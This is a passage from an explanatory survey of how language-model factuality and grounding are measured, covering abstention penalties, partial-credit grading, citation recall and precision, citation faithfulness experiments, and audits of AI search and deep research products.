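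In the example of Models A and B, A scores higher as long as the penalty for an error is less than a third of a point. With a penalty of 3 points, A scores −60 and B scores 20. With a penalty of 9, A scores −300 and B scores −40, so both would have scored higher by answering no questions.

The same team tested the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*), which ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. With no scoring rule in the question, o4-mini was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%, and it abstained on the rest. o4-mini therefore ranked higher on accuracy. When the team told both models that there was no penalty for mistakes, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and scored slightly higher than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%, which shows that its lower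 accuracy in the first test came from abstaining.

They also tried a simple way of reducing errors on four larger models. The model answers twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. This lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 71% to 61%. But with a one-point penalty for errors, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52, and the other three also improved. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

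When the question stated the rule, the method beat the ordinary models at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence, because a model told never to abstain cannot use that method. The team instead had the model choose the better of its two answers.

The larger argument shows that a developer who cared only about accuracy would want a model that guesses, but it doesn't show how far developers behave this way. OpenAI itself released GPT-5-mini, which abstained on 63% of SimpleQA and had the lower accuracy. The experiments also don't test whether new scoring rules would change what companies build, only which models the rules would favour.

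Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be, so a model could follow a stated threshold perfectly in a test and still guess in ordinary use. Stating the threshold also does not make a model good at judging how likely it is to be right. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four of the larger models scored below zero without the extra checking step, although they were told the penalty and could have scored zero by abstaining on every question.

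No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does little harm, while an overestimate of how many people a lift can carry could kill someone. Sometimes people want a guess. The pub quiz team loses nothing by writing down a wrong year for the Harrow Bridge, so Model A is more useful to them. I think the proposal is most useful for reporting results. Given scores at several penalties, readers can pick the one that fits how serious a wrong answer would be for them, which they can't do with a single accuracy figure.

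### Answers that are partly right

SimpleQA's three grades have no category for an answer that is half right, or one that is right but includes a mistake. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, use eight classes instead. The table lists them from best to worst, although the top three count as equally good. It also shows how annotators classified three older models' answers to about 1,000 exam-style questions.

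| Class | Meaning | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | the reference answer, word for word | 111 | 84 | 48 |
| Equivalent | the same meaning in other words | 268 | 232 | 296 |
| Alternative-correct | a different answer that is also right | 235 | 102 | 242 |
| Overinclusive-valid | right, with true additions | 213 | 114 | 225 |
| Partial | only some of what the question requires | 37 | 251 | 73 |
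| Overinclusive-invalid | right, with a false or unsupported addition | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Invalid | wrong in some other way | 123 | 206 | 91 |
| Contradictory | conflicts with the reference answer or the question | 6 | 3 | 8 |

A program that accepted only exact matches would give GPT-4o about 11%, although more than 80% of its answers were right. The ranking of the models also depends on how partial answers are counted. GPT-4o beats Qwen3-8B by 827 to 811 if they count as wrong, but loses by 864 to 884 if they count as right. The table also shows that Gemini 2.0 Flash was particularly prone to incomplete answers, which made up a quarter of its total. None of the eight classes is for abstentions, so the scheme cannot separate an honest "I don't know" from other failures.

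Yotkova and colleagues also built CAP-Correctness, a dataset of 8,827 example answers in these classes, and a program that scores answers by entailment. The program turns the reference answer and the model's answer into full statements. It then estimates how far each entails the other, giving 30% credit where the relation is neutral. Entailment from the reference to the model's answer counts for 85% of the score, and the reverse counts for 15%.

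Suppose the question is when the Harrow Bridge opened and how many spans it has, and the reference answer is "1932, four spans". The answer "1932" is partial. The reference entails this answer, but not the other way around, so under ideal conditions it scores 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.895. The answer "1932, four spans, built of stone" is complete and true, but because the reference does not mention stone, it scores only 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405.

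The program makes this mistake in practice. When it compared a partial answer with a complete one that had true additions, it ranked the pair as intended only 16% of the time. Across all classes, it ranked pairs as intended 78% of the time, compared with 61% for the best older measure in the comparison. It also gives low scores to alternative-correct answers. If the question asks for three European cities and the reference lists Paris, Rome and Madrid, then "Vienna, Oslo and Prague" is correct but doesn't entail anything in the reference.

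The researchers chose the order of the classes, and someone who wants short answers might prefer a partial answer to a complete one with additions. A language model helped produce the answers and labels in CAP-Correctness. Human annotators relabelled 1,638 of the answers and mostly agreed with the existing labels, but only one person looked at each answer, so it is unknown how often two people would agree.

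### Scoring long answers

A biography or a report may contain dozens of claims, and no single reference answer covers them all. FActScore (2023) made it common to grade such text claim by claim. Its software splits a biography into short claims, looks for each one in Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with web search. A language model writes queries for each claim and checks whether the results support it.

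Scoring answers by their share of supported claims favours short ones. A biography with five claims, all supported, scores 100%, while one with 50 claims, 45 of them supported, scores 90%. SAFE's score therefore includes a target, K, for the number of supported claims a reader would want. Completeness is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, and the final score is the harmonic mean of completeness and the supported share. If K is 50, the short biography scores 0.18 and the long one 0.90. But K is a guess about what readers want, and the score gives trivial facts the same weight as useful ones.

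Both methods also depend on the quality of their sources, and some sentences, such as opinions and advice, can't be checked against a source. VeriScore (2024) addressed the second problem by extracting only verifiable claims.

A more recent approach is to decide beforehand which facts an answer must include. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entries. One question asks for about 200 words on the actor Robin Williams, including his occupation, place of birth and children. Software first compares the response with a description of Williams, to catch answers about someone else, and then checks the three facts. Each fact is worth a point, and a missing fact earns nothing. This restores something like a reference answer and penalises omissions without a target such as K.

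KGHaluBench also gives one point for an abstention, so a model should answer only if it expects to get more than one of the three facts right. The benchmark chooses subjects at random, which makes memorised answers less useful, and one of its measures adjusts for how obscure the subjects are. However, the fact check covers only those three facts, so a response could invent a film or an award elsewhere in its 200 words and still get full marks. The check on the subject agreed with human judges 79% of the time and the check on individual facts 88%, so small differences between models' scores deserve little weight.

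### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A test that compares only final answers cannot show how the model arrived at them. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, a model that can answer 47% of the questions correctly and guesses the rest will score about 60%. About 13 of every 60 correct answers are then lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are less likely on open questions, but a model can still reach the right answer through two errors that cancel out, or by generalizing from a few cases without proof. Similarly, in the intensive-care study described earlier, many correct diagnoses came with reasons that the patient's record did not support.

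The difference is clear in mathematics because experts can mark a proof line by line. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and experienced judges marked the full solutions. The models did well in contests that require only a numerical answer, but on these problems Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points and every other model earned less than 5%. Typical faults included dismissing the hard step as obvious and generalising from small examples. Olympiad problems are also harder than those in most numerical-answer contests, so unsound reasoning explains only part of the gap.

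Models soon got much better at writing proofs. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with full written proofs, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026, AI systems were solving open research problems, sometimes with proofs that a computer can check. Only graders who read the proofs can see this progress, because a test that records only the final number gives the same mark to a sound solution and a lucky one.

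Tests with known answers also tend to use questions that are easy to mark, but people ask many other kinds. Even among the exam-style questions used by Yotkova and colleagues, nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's answers were right but different from the reference. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones but means landlines. An answer about mobile phones may be true and still miss the point, and nobody could tell that from the question alone. Someone who wants help with a difficult letter or a plan for a week in Lisbon has no reference answer in mind.

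## Checking claims against documents: measuring grounding

Many questions have no reference answer, but a grader can often still compare an answer with a document. The user may have supplied the document, or the model may have found it by searching. The grader checks whether the document supports each claim, which doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true.

### The "according to" test

Much of this work builds on the test, introduced earlier, of whether an ordinary listener would accept "According to this source, ..." followed by the claim. Rashkin and colleagues call the full standard "Attributable to Identified Sources". It also requires the system to supply the source with its statement and lets graders choose how confident the listener must be.

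The time of the statement also matters. One example sentence is "George Harrison died over 15 years ago." If the source gives the date of death as 29 November 2001, the sentence failed the test in 2010 and has passed it since the end of 2016.

The standard does not require the source to be true, because "according to" reports what a source contains without endorsing it. Suppose a newspaper gives 1931 as the year the Harrow Bridge opened, but the bridge actually opened in 1932. A grader who applies the test properly will pass the claim "According to the newspaper, the Harrow Bridge opened in 1931" and fail the same claim with 1932 as the year, even though 1932 is correct.

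This separation is useful in practice because historians who disagree about when the bridge opened can still agree on what the newspaper printed. Trained annotators showed moderate to high agreement when they applied the standard to conversations, summaries and descriptions of tables. The disadvantage is that a system with bad documents can get a perfect score.

### Citation recall and precision

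Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this idea into an automatic benchmark called ALCE. A system receives a question and a large collection of 100-word passages. It writes an answer and cites up to three passages for each sentence. An entailment model then calculates two scores:

- *Citation recall* is the share of sentences whose cited passages, taken together, entail the sentence. A sentence without a citation scores zero.
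- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation earns credit only if its sentence passed the recall check and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if its passage does not entail the sentence alone and the other cited passages still entail the sentence without it.

Suppose a system writes four sentences about the Harrow Bridge.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Citations with credit |
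|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932 and has four spans. | A gives the year, B gives the spans | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| It carries a railway. | B mentions the railway, C describes another bridge | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Its builders used local stone. | D does not mention stone | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| It is the oldest bridge in the county. | none | 0 | no citations |

Two of the four sentences pass, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations get credit, so precision is 60%. In the first row, neither passage supports the whole sentence alone, but both get credit because the sentence needs both. *Citation accuracy*, the share of citations whose source supports the claim, does not count passages that support the claim only in combination.

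Gao and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the precision rule. Suppose the first sentence had cited one passage with both facts and another with only the number of spans. The rule would count the second passage as irrelevant, although it confirms half of the sentence.

ALCE also measured correctness, and its results, though from models that are now very old, show that grounding can improve a great deal while correctness stays almost the same. In one test on ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT answered from memory, and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers contained 38.3% of the reference facts and had a citation recall of 26.7%. When ChatGPT instead received five passages with each question, citation recall was 73.6%, but the answers contained only slightly more of the reference facts, at 40.4%. Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT write four answers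 to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall. This raised recall to 84.8% and left correctness at 40.2%.

A system can also get high citation scores without answering the question. When Gao and colleagues copied the first retrieved passage as the answer and cited it, the citation scores were almost perfect. ALCE has to detect this with its other scores, and the copied passage scored badly on fluency because it was unnaturally long. Using only the first two sentences of the passage also gave excellent citation scores, but the answer left out most of what the question asked for.

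### FACTS Grounding and the empty answer

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, builds a safeguard against such answers into its grounding score. The researchers wrote its 1,719 tasks with the help of human raters. Each task consists of a document, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run to as many as 32,000. One task pairs an article about window-cleaning robots with a request to explain how the robots work and what they mean for the people who do the job now. The raters avoided tasks that call for creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge.

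Three judge models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each response. A judge passes the response only if the document supports every claim that needs support. A remark such as "Enjoy your fruit!" needs none. Each judge's score is the percentage of responses it passes, and the benchmark averages the three scores. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models tend to rate their own answers higher, in this case by an average of 3.23%.

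One unsupported claim is enough to fail a response, so long answers are more likely to fail. If each claim independently has a 99% chance of being supported, a response with five claims passes 95% of the time, while one with 20 claims passes 82% of the time. The safest response therefore makes very few claims. For example, if a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the model could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The financial report supports this reply, but the reply gives none of the reasons the user asked for.

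The benchmark therefore first has three judges decide whether each response addresses the user's request. If all three decide that it does not, the response counts as inaccurate, however well the document supports it. The remaining responses keep their grounding results.

This lowered the average scores of the nine models by between 0.4 and 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the most, falling from 85.8 to 82.9, and dropped from first place to second behind an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two models were within a point of each other before and after, and the margin of error was nearly two points, so the change in ranking means little. The small effect may mean that few models gave empty answers, or that the rule is lenient, since a response needs only one judge's approval to pass. The rule is probably more important as a deterrent, because without it a developer could raise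 a model's score by training it to be vague.

The rule sets only a minimum. A response that gives only one of three reasons for the fall in revenue could pass both stages, and the score would not show that the other two are missing.

### Recall, search and grounding in one model

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) combines an updated version of this test with three others. In one, the model must answer factual questions from memory. In another, it can search the web for facts that are hard to find, such as the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. The third is about images. The table gives the percentages for six of the 15 models, and the overall score includes the image test.

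| Model | Recall from memory | Search | Grounding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 61.8 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 | 69.9 | 50.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro came first on recall and search but fourth on grounding, behind the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contrast is sharper between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose overall scores are within two points of each other. o3 did almost twice as well on recall, and Flash did almost twice as well on grounding. On these figures, a company that wanted summaries of its own contracts should have chosen Flash, even though o3's overall score was very slightly higher.

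Scores can be compared between models within a column, but not between columns. Cheng and colleagues kept a recall question only if five other models had all failed to answer it, and they removed search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. A model that scores 57% on recall and 36% on grounding is therefore not necessarily better at recall than at grounding.

The search test also measures correctness, even though it uses documents. A judge compares the final answer with a reference answer and does not check whether the search results support it. A model that found nothing useful could still get full marks if it had learned about the film in training.

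The grounding scores are not comparable with those from the original benchmark either, because the tasks are the same but the judges are now Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Neither is a Claude model, so any preference judges have for models from their own family could now favour Google and OpenAI. Such a preference cannot explain all the results, since o3, an OpenAI model, came second to last on grounding.

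### Reporting correctness and grounding together

Separate scores for correctness and grounding do not show how many answers are both correct and grounded. If 80% of a system's answers are correct and 80% are grounded, the share that are both could be anywhere from 60%, if every answer that fails one test passes the other, to 80%, if the same answers pass both. Someone who needs true statements backed by a source needs to know this combined share.

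*From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* reports it for SimpleMem and other systems that help AI agents look up past conversations, including the authors' own system, QEMem. The first row of the table comes from the paper, and the others either come from it or are calculated from its figures.

| | QEMem | SimpleMem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully grounded | 73.2% | 73.6% |
| Correct but not fully grounded | 17.9% | 8.2% |
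| Fully grounded but not correct | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| Neither, including abstentions | 4.4% | 9.5% |

QEMem scores about 91% on correctness, well ahead of SimpleMem's 82%. SimpleMem scores higher on grounding, 82.3% to 77.7%, though that gap is small enough to be due to chance. They are level on the joint score, so QEMem's lead in correctness comes from correct answers that include something the conversations don't support. That may be fine for someone who wants a quick reminder of where a friend went on holiday, but less so for someone who has to prove what a client agreed to.

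A fully grounded answer can be wrong when it leaves something out. If a question asks which cities somebody visited and the answer names only two of the three, the source conversations support both names, but the answer is incomplete.

The rule that every claim must have support again affects the comparison. QEMem beat another system, NEMORI, by 77.7% to 62.2% on full grounding, but NEMORI's answers contained 4.9 claims on average and QEMem's only 2.7. NEMORI had a slightly higher share of supported claims, at 91.2% against 89.6%. If claims passed or failed independently, these figures alone would predict that 64% of NEMORI's answers and 74% of QEMem's would be fully grounded, close to the actual results. When the judge considered only the claims that made up the final answer and ignored added explanations, the gap shrank to 79.3% against 76.7%. The evidence suggests that QEMem scored higher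 because it makes fewer claims, rather than because each claim is more reliable. All these figures are estimates from 240 questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 both writing the answers and judging them.

An average of separate scores is no substitute for a joint score, because a gain in one score can hide a loss in another. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, measure models with Trust-Score, the average of scores for correctness, citations, and declining to answer when the documents are insufficient. They trained several small models with rewards for correct and well-cited answers, and Trust-Score usually rose. But for a version of Qwen3-4B that did not reason before answering, correctness on a set of factual questions fell from 62.5 to 51.3. Its Trust-Score fell only from 58.2 to 55.5, which implies that its citation score rose by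 about five points.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

None of these scores show where an answer came from. A model can remember a fact from training, write it down and then look for a document to cite. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if it meets three conditions:

1. The system retrieved the document and gave it to the model.
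2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

ALCE and similar benchmarks check the second condition. The third is much harder to check, as an example from Wallat and colleagues shows. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model receives two documents. Document 1 names Berlin as the capital, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answers from what it learned in training and cites document 1 because it happens to contain the same answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If the model cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is unfaithful and incorrect. The first two cases look identical to the user.

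Wallat and colleagues could not directly observe why a model cites a document, so they tested it indirectly. If a model cites a document because it used information from that document, adding a few irrelevant words to a different document should not change the citation. They used Command R+, a model that Cohere designed for answering questions from documents.

The model first answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited them. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage, where it conveyed no information. The model answered again, and the researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage. They could make this comparison in the 63% to 70% of cases where the model repeated the original phrase.

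The result depended heavily on which passage they altered. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as post-rationalisation of up to 57% of citations, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure as a finding about current systems. The experiment supports a narrower claim. It tested one model, and 57% is the highest of three results. The figure is also the share of cases in which a planted phrase led to a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that a model attached afterwards.

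Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they checked how often the model would have cited each altered passage without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

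The control makes the 55% result hard to interpret. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model had already cited for something else, it cited those passages in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words, it cited them in 100% of cases, because the researchers had selected passages with citations. A high citation rate for these passages therefore mostly reflects how they were selected. The 57% condition doesn't have this problem, since it used passages that the model had not cited in its first answer.

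In that condition, Qwen's rate was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 2.9% on a set that used web pages. The rate therefore varies too much for the 57% reported for Command R+ to describe language models in general. These results don't show that 57% was wrong for Command R+, because the models and prompts were different, and Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation only if it belonged to the same statement as before.

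Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' rates were mostly close to the original model's, and none was clearly better. The study could detect only changes of about seven points or more, so the agents may have improved by less than that. The researchers also supplied the passages, and the agents might behave differently when they search for themselves.

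Neither experiment measures the most interesting case, a correct citation that comes from word matching. A cartoon summary with four extra words does not support the claim about *The Dark Knight*, so the new citation is wrong, and a careful check of the source would expose it. The experiments show that matching words can determine what a model cites, so some correct citations plausibly come from word matching too, but they do not show how many.

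*The Deterministic Horizon* proposes a more direct measure. For a claim c and a document d, its score is

CAS = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed)

where P is the probability that the model makes the claim. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering "1932" when it receives the archive page about the Harrow Bridge. If it has a 10% chance without the page, the score is 0.85, and the page evidently mattered. If it has a 93% chance without the page, the score is 0.02, and the model probably knew the year already.

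The measure fails when documents duplicate each other. If two pages both give the year and the model relies on both, removing either one changes almost nothing, and each scores close to zero. A low score therefore shows that the model didn't need the document, but the model may still have used it.

### Does it matter, if the source supports the claim?

A source that supports a claim supports it equally well whether or not the model used it. A reader who opens the source and finds the claim there may not care how the citation came about. People also write down facts they know and look up references afterwards, which is fine if the reference is good. For a claim about the capital of Germany, a correct citation is all the reader needs.

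Grounding matters more when the reader doesn't check the citations. Most people open few of the citations in a long answer and treat the rest as a sign that the model did some research. If the model wrote the answer from memory, that impression is false. The model didn't use the documents to correct its mistakes, so the uncited parts of the answer are no better than they would have been without a search. A reader who checks one citation then learns little about the others.

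How a model reaches its answer also matters when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a patient asks whether a drug is safe, and the model finds three studies that favour it and three that don't. A model that starts from a remembered answer can cite only the three studies that support it. Each citation will pass a check, but the answer won't reflect the evidence as a whole. Wallat and colleagues make a related point about law and medicine, where documents are so complex that a reader may be unable to tell whether they support the claim. People in such fields have to rely more on how the model produces its answers because they can't easily check the answers themselves.

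Grounding also matters to developers because when a company corrects a mistake in its documents, a system that uses them will start giving the right answer. A system that answers from memory may repeat the mistake and cite the corrected page.

Support is enough for a single claim that the reader will check. Faithfulness matters more as the number of unchecked claims grows, but no one has yet found a reliable way to measure it for ordinary answers.

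### Kinds of support

A source may support a claim more or less strongly than a pass suggests. In an example from Sarkar and colleagues, the source contains one sentence, "The cat sat on the mat", and users ask different questions about it.

| Answer | Relation to the source |
|---|---|
| The cat sat on the mat. | quotation |
| It sat on the mat. | partial paraphrase |
| The cat is able to sit. | deduction |
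| An animal sat on the mat. | deduction with an added assumption, that a cat is an animal |

All four pass a yes-or-no test. That is harmless in the cat example, but added assumptions can matter much more in other cases. If a user gives a model a company report and asks whether the company is doing well, no sentence in the report answers the question. The model has to decide, for example, whether revenue growth matters more than debt, and then combine several figures into a judgment. The user might accept every figure but reject the judgment. Sarkar and colleagues worry that a label such as "supported" will discourage people from asking how the source supports the answer. They want interfaces to show the kind of support, so that readers know which claims to examine more closely.

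An audit of QEMem gives some evidence for their view. Before it answers, the system writes notes, each with a claim and a quotation from the stored conversations. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the notes, 99.1% of the quotations matched the source. But a judge model that examined 144 of the notes estimated that the source fully supported only 67.0% of the claims. Nearly all the others were partly supported. Typically, the central fact was right, but the note added a date or a name that the source did not establish. A yes-or-no test would have to count these partly supported claims as either supported or unsupported, so the same notes could score about 99% or 67%.

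Sarkar and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that annotators could apply such labels consistently. Almost any inference relies on some unstated assumption, so the last category in the table could absorb most of the others. Even inferring "The cat is able to sit" requires the assumption, however hard to deny, that whatever happened was possible for the cat. A scheme with many fine distinctions might satisfy philosophers but be too difficult for annotators to apply, while one with few might be too vague to help readers.

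They also see difficulties in deciding what to label. A sentence may contain both a quotation and an inference, so its label depends on how the annotator divides it. Support may come from several passages that are each insufficient on their own, or from passages that partly contradict each other. What counts as a reasonable inference may differ between a legal opinion and a meeting summary.

Sarkar and colleagues propose to find out by experiment. They would draft definitions with examples and counterexamples, have people label a sample of statements and sources, and revise the categories that annotators confuse. They would keep a distinction only if trained annotators could apply it reliably and it made a difference to readers.

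## Audits of search, research, legal and news tools

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people compare answers from four AI search products with the web pages they cited. The citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to.

A study like this is an *audit*, which examines a finished product as its customers use it. In a benchmark such as ALCE, researchers choose a collection of documents and test how well a model cites them. A product retrieves its own sources from the live web, and its design also affects the number of searches, the length of the answer and the links displayed. Auditors usually type their questions into the product's website, save the whole answer with its links, and then open the links. They see what a customer would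 have received, including faults in the search software rather than the language model. But they can rarely tell which part was at fault, because companies disclose little about how their products work.

The same model may behave differently from one product to another. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research tools, therefore labels each result as coming from a finished product, a model with built-in search, or a model that researchers placed inside other search software.

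### DeepTRACE: which source supports which claim

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public systems and dated its results to 27 August 2025. Four of the systems were search modes, which write a fairly short answer from a few web pages. The other five were *deep research* modes, which search repeatedly and then write a report.

Each system received 303 questions. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135 of them, including one about the main models used in computational hydrology. The other 168 came from a website about public controversies and were worded to favour one side, such as a question about why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels.

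A language model split each answer into statements and set aside filler such as "That's a great question!" Other software downloaded the text of the sources. The researchers then built two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source:

- In the citation grid, C, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it doesn't.
- In the support grid, S, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. A judge model that agreed only moderately with human annotators filled in this grid.

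Their worked example is an answer with seven statements and five sources.

| Statement | Sources it cites | Cited sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | none |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | none |
| 7 | none | none |

Citation accuracy is the number of cells that are 1 in both grids, divided by the number of citations:

citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC = 4/7

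*Citation thoroughness* divides the same numerator by the total number of supporting pairs in S, which is ten in the example. Source 4 supports statement 1, for instance, but the statement cites only source 1.

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS = 4/10

The third measure is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports. Six of the seven statements are relevant, and only statement 3 has no support in any listed source, so the share is 1/6. This measure can differ from citation accuracy because a statement can cite the wrong source while another listed source supports it. This happens with statement 6, and a reader who follows its link won't find the evidence there.

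Low thoroughness is less serious than low accuracy. If three pages confirm that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1932, an answer that cites one of them gives the reader enough to check the date, but it scores one out of three for thoroughness on that statement.

The table gives results for the five deep research modes and GPT-5's search mode. All figures except the number of statements are percentages.

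| System | Statements per answer | Unsupported | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 | 54.7 |
| YouChat deep research | 52.7 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5 search | 34.9 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 17.9 | 69.7 |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 | 94.8 |
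| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 | 80.1 |

GPT-5 had both the highest and the lowest citation accuracy, depending on the mode, so a reader can't infer much about a product's citations from the model it uses. Even with the best result, a reader has a lot to check. A typical GPT-5 report had about 124 relevant statements, and if 12.5% of those had no support, the report contained about 15 unsupported claims. These claims may still be true, since Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct.

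The highest figure, Perplexity's 97.5%, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. Perplexity's reports had about one citation for every five statements, or roughly six per report. If 58% of those were accurate, three or four citations in each report led to a page that supported the statement. But if 97.5% of statements had no support, a report of 30 statements contained, on average, less than one supported statement. The figures for Copilot conflict in the same way. Perhaps the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge excluded as filler, although it was instructed to treat nearly every sentence with a citation as relevant. The GPT-5 deep research results are also odd, because three different measures are all 87.5%. The table is good evidence that the products differed greatly in August 2025, but the exact rates are doubtful.

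An answer to a debate question counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for each side. By this standard, more than half of every listed system's answers were one-sided. When the researchers asked GPT-5 why bottled water should be banned, it mostly argued for a ban, and when they asked why it should not be banned, it argued against one. Someone preparing for a debate might want that, but someone trying to form an opinion would get only one side of the argument, even if the citations were good.

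### More recent tests of research reports

These systems are now more than a year old, and newer tests grade additional qualities. For the 100 tasks in *DRACO* (2026), researchers anonymized and edited real requests to Perplexity's deep research product. The tasks cover ten fields and need sources from 40 countries. Each task has its own rubric, which draws on expert knowledge and separately grades factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation, and citation quality.

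Real requests make the tasks more realistic, but the results still need careful interpretation. According to Steel.dev, a company that collects benchmark scores, the highest score in the original paper was 70.5%, for Perplexity's product running Claude Opus 4.6. Perplexity also created the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 later scored 65.3% in a separate test with a stricter judge model. That test covered only 93 of the tasks because Fable 5's content filters blocked the other seven. The two scores therefore can't be used to tell which system is better.

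The four marks are also worth reading separately. Harvard's D3, a research institute, notes that the systems did best at producing polished, well-structured output, which is where non-specialists have the most trouble finding errors.

*DREAM* (2026) compared three open-source research agents on 50 doctoral-level questions and found a particularly wide gap between factuality and citation integrity. Tongyi Deep Research came second on factuality, with 55.09, but scored only 1.03 on citation integrity. Smolagents Open Deep Research scored 4.78 on citation integrity, although it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Both agents rarely attributed claims to particular sources, so their low scores mainly reflect missing citations rather than false ones, and readers could not easily have told which claims to trust.

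*CompareDR* (November 2026) graded 360 reports from nine systems, individually and in pairs. Comparing pairs helps when two reports both pass a checklist but one has the better analysis. It also brings back human preference as a standard, with the weaknesses described earlier.

### Does the cited page exist?

A citation can fail because its source does not exist, does not support the claim, or is of poor quality, and fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. For example, a report that gives a date for the Harrow Bridge might link to an archive page that never existed, a real page about another bridge, or a newspaper that gives the same date but is wrong.

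Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether web addresses in reports by ten systems pointed to pages that exist or once existed. They collected about 23,000 addresses and had software request each one. If an address failed to load, the software looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. A saved copy meant that the page had once existed. If there was no copy, the researchers classified the address as hallucinated.

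| System | Failed to load | No archived copy | Archived but now dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

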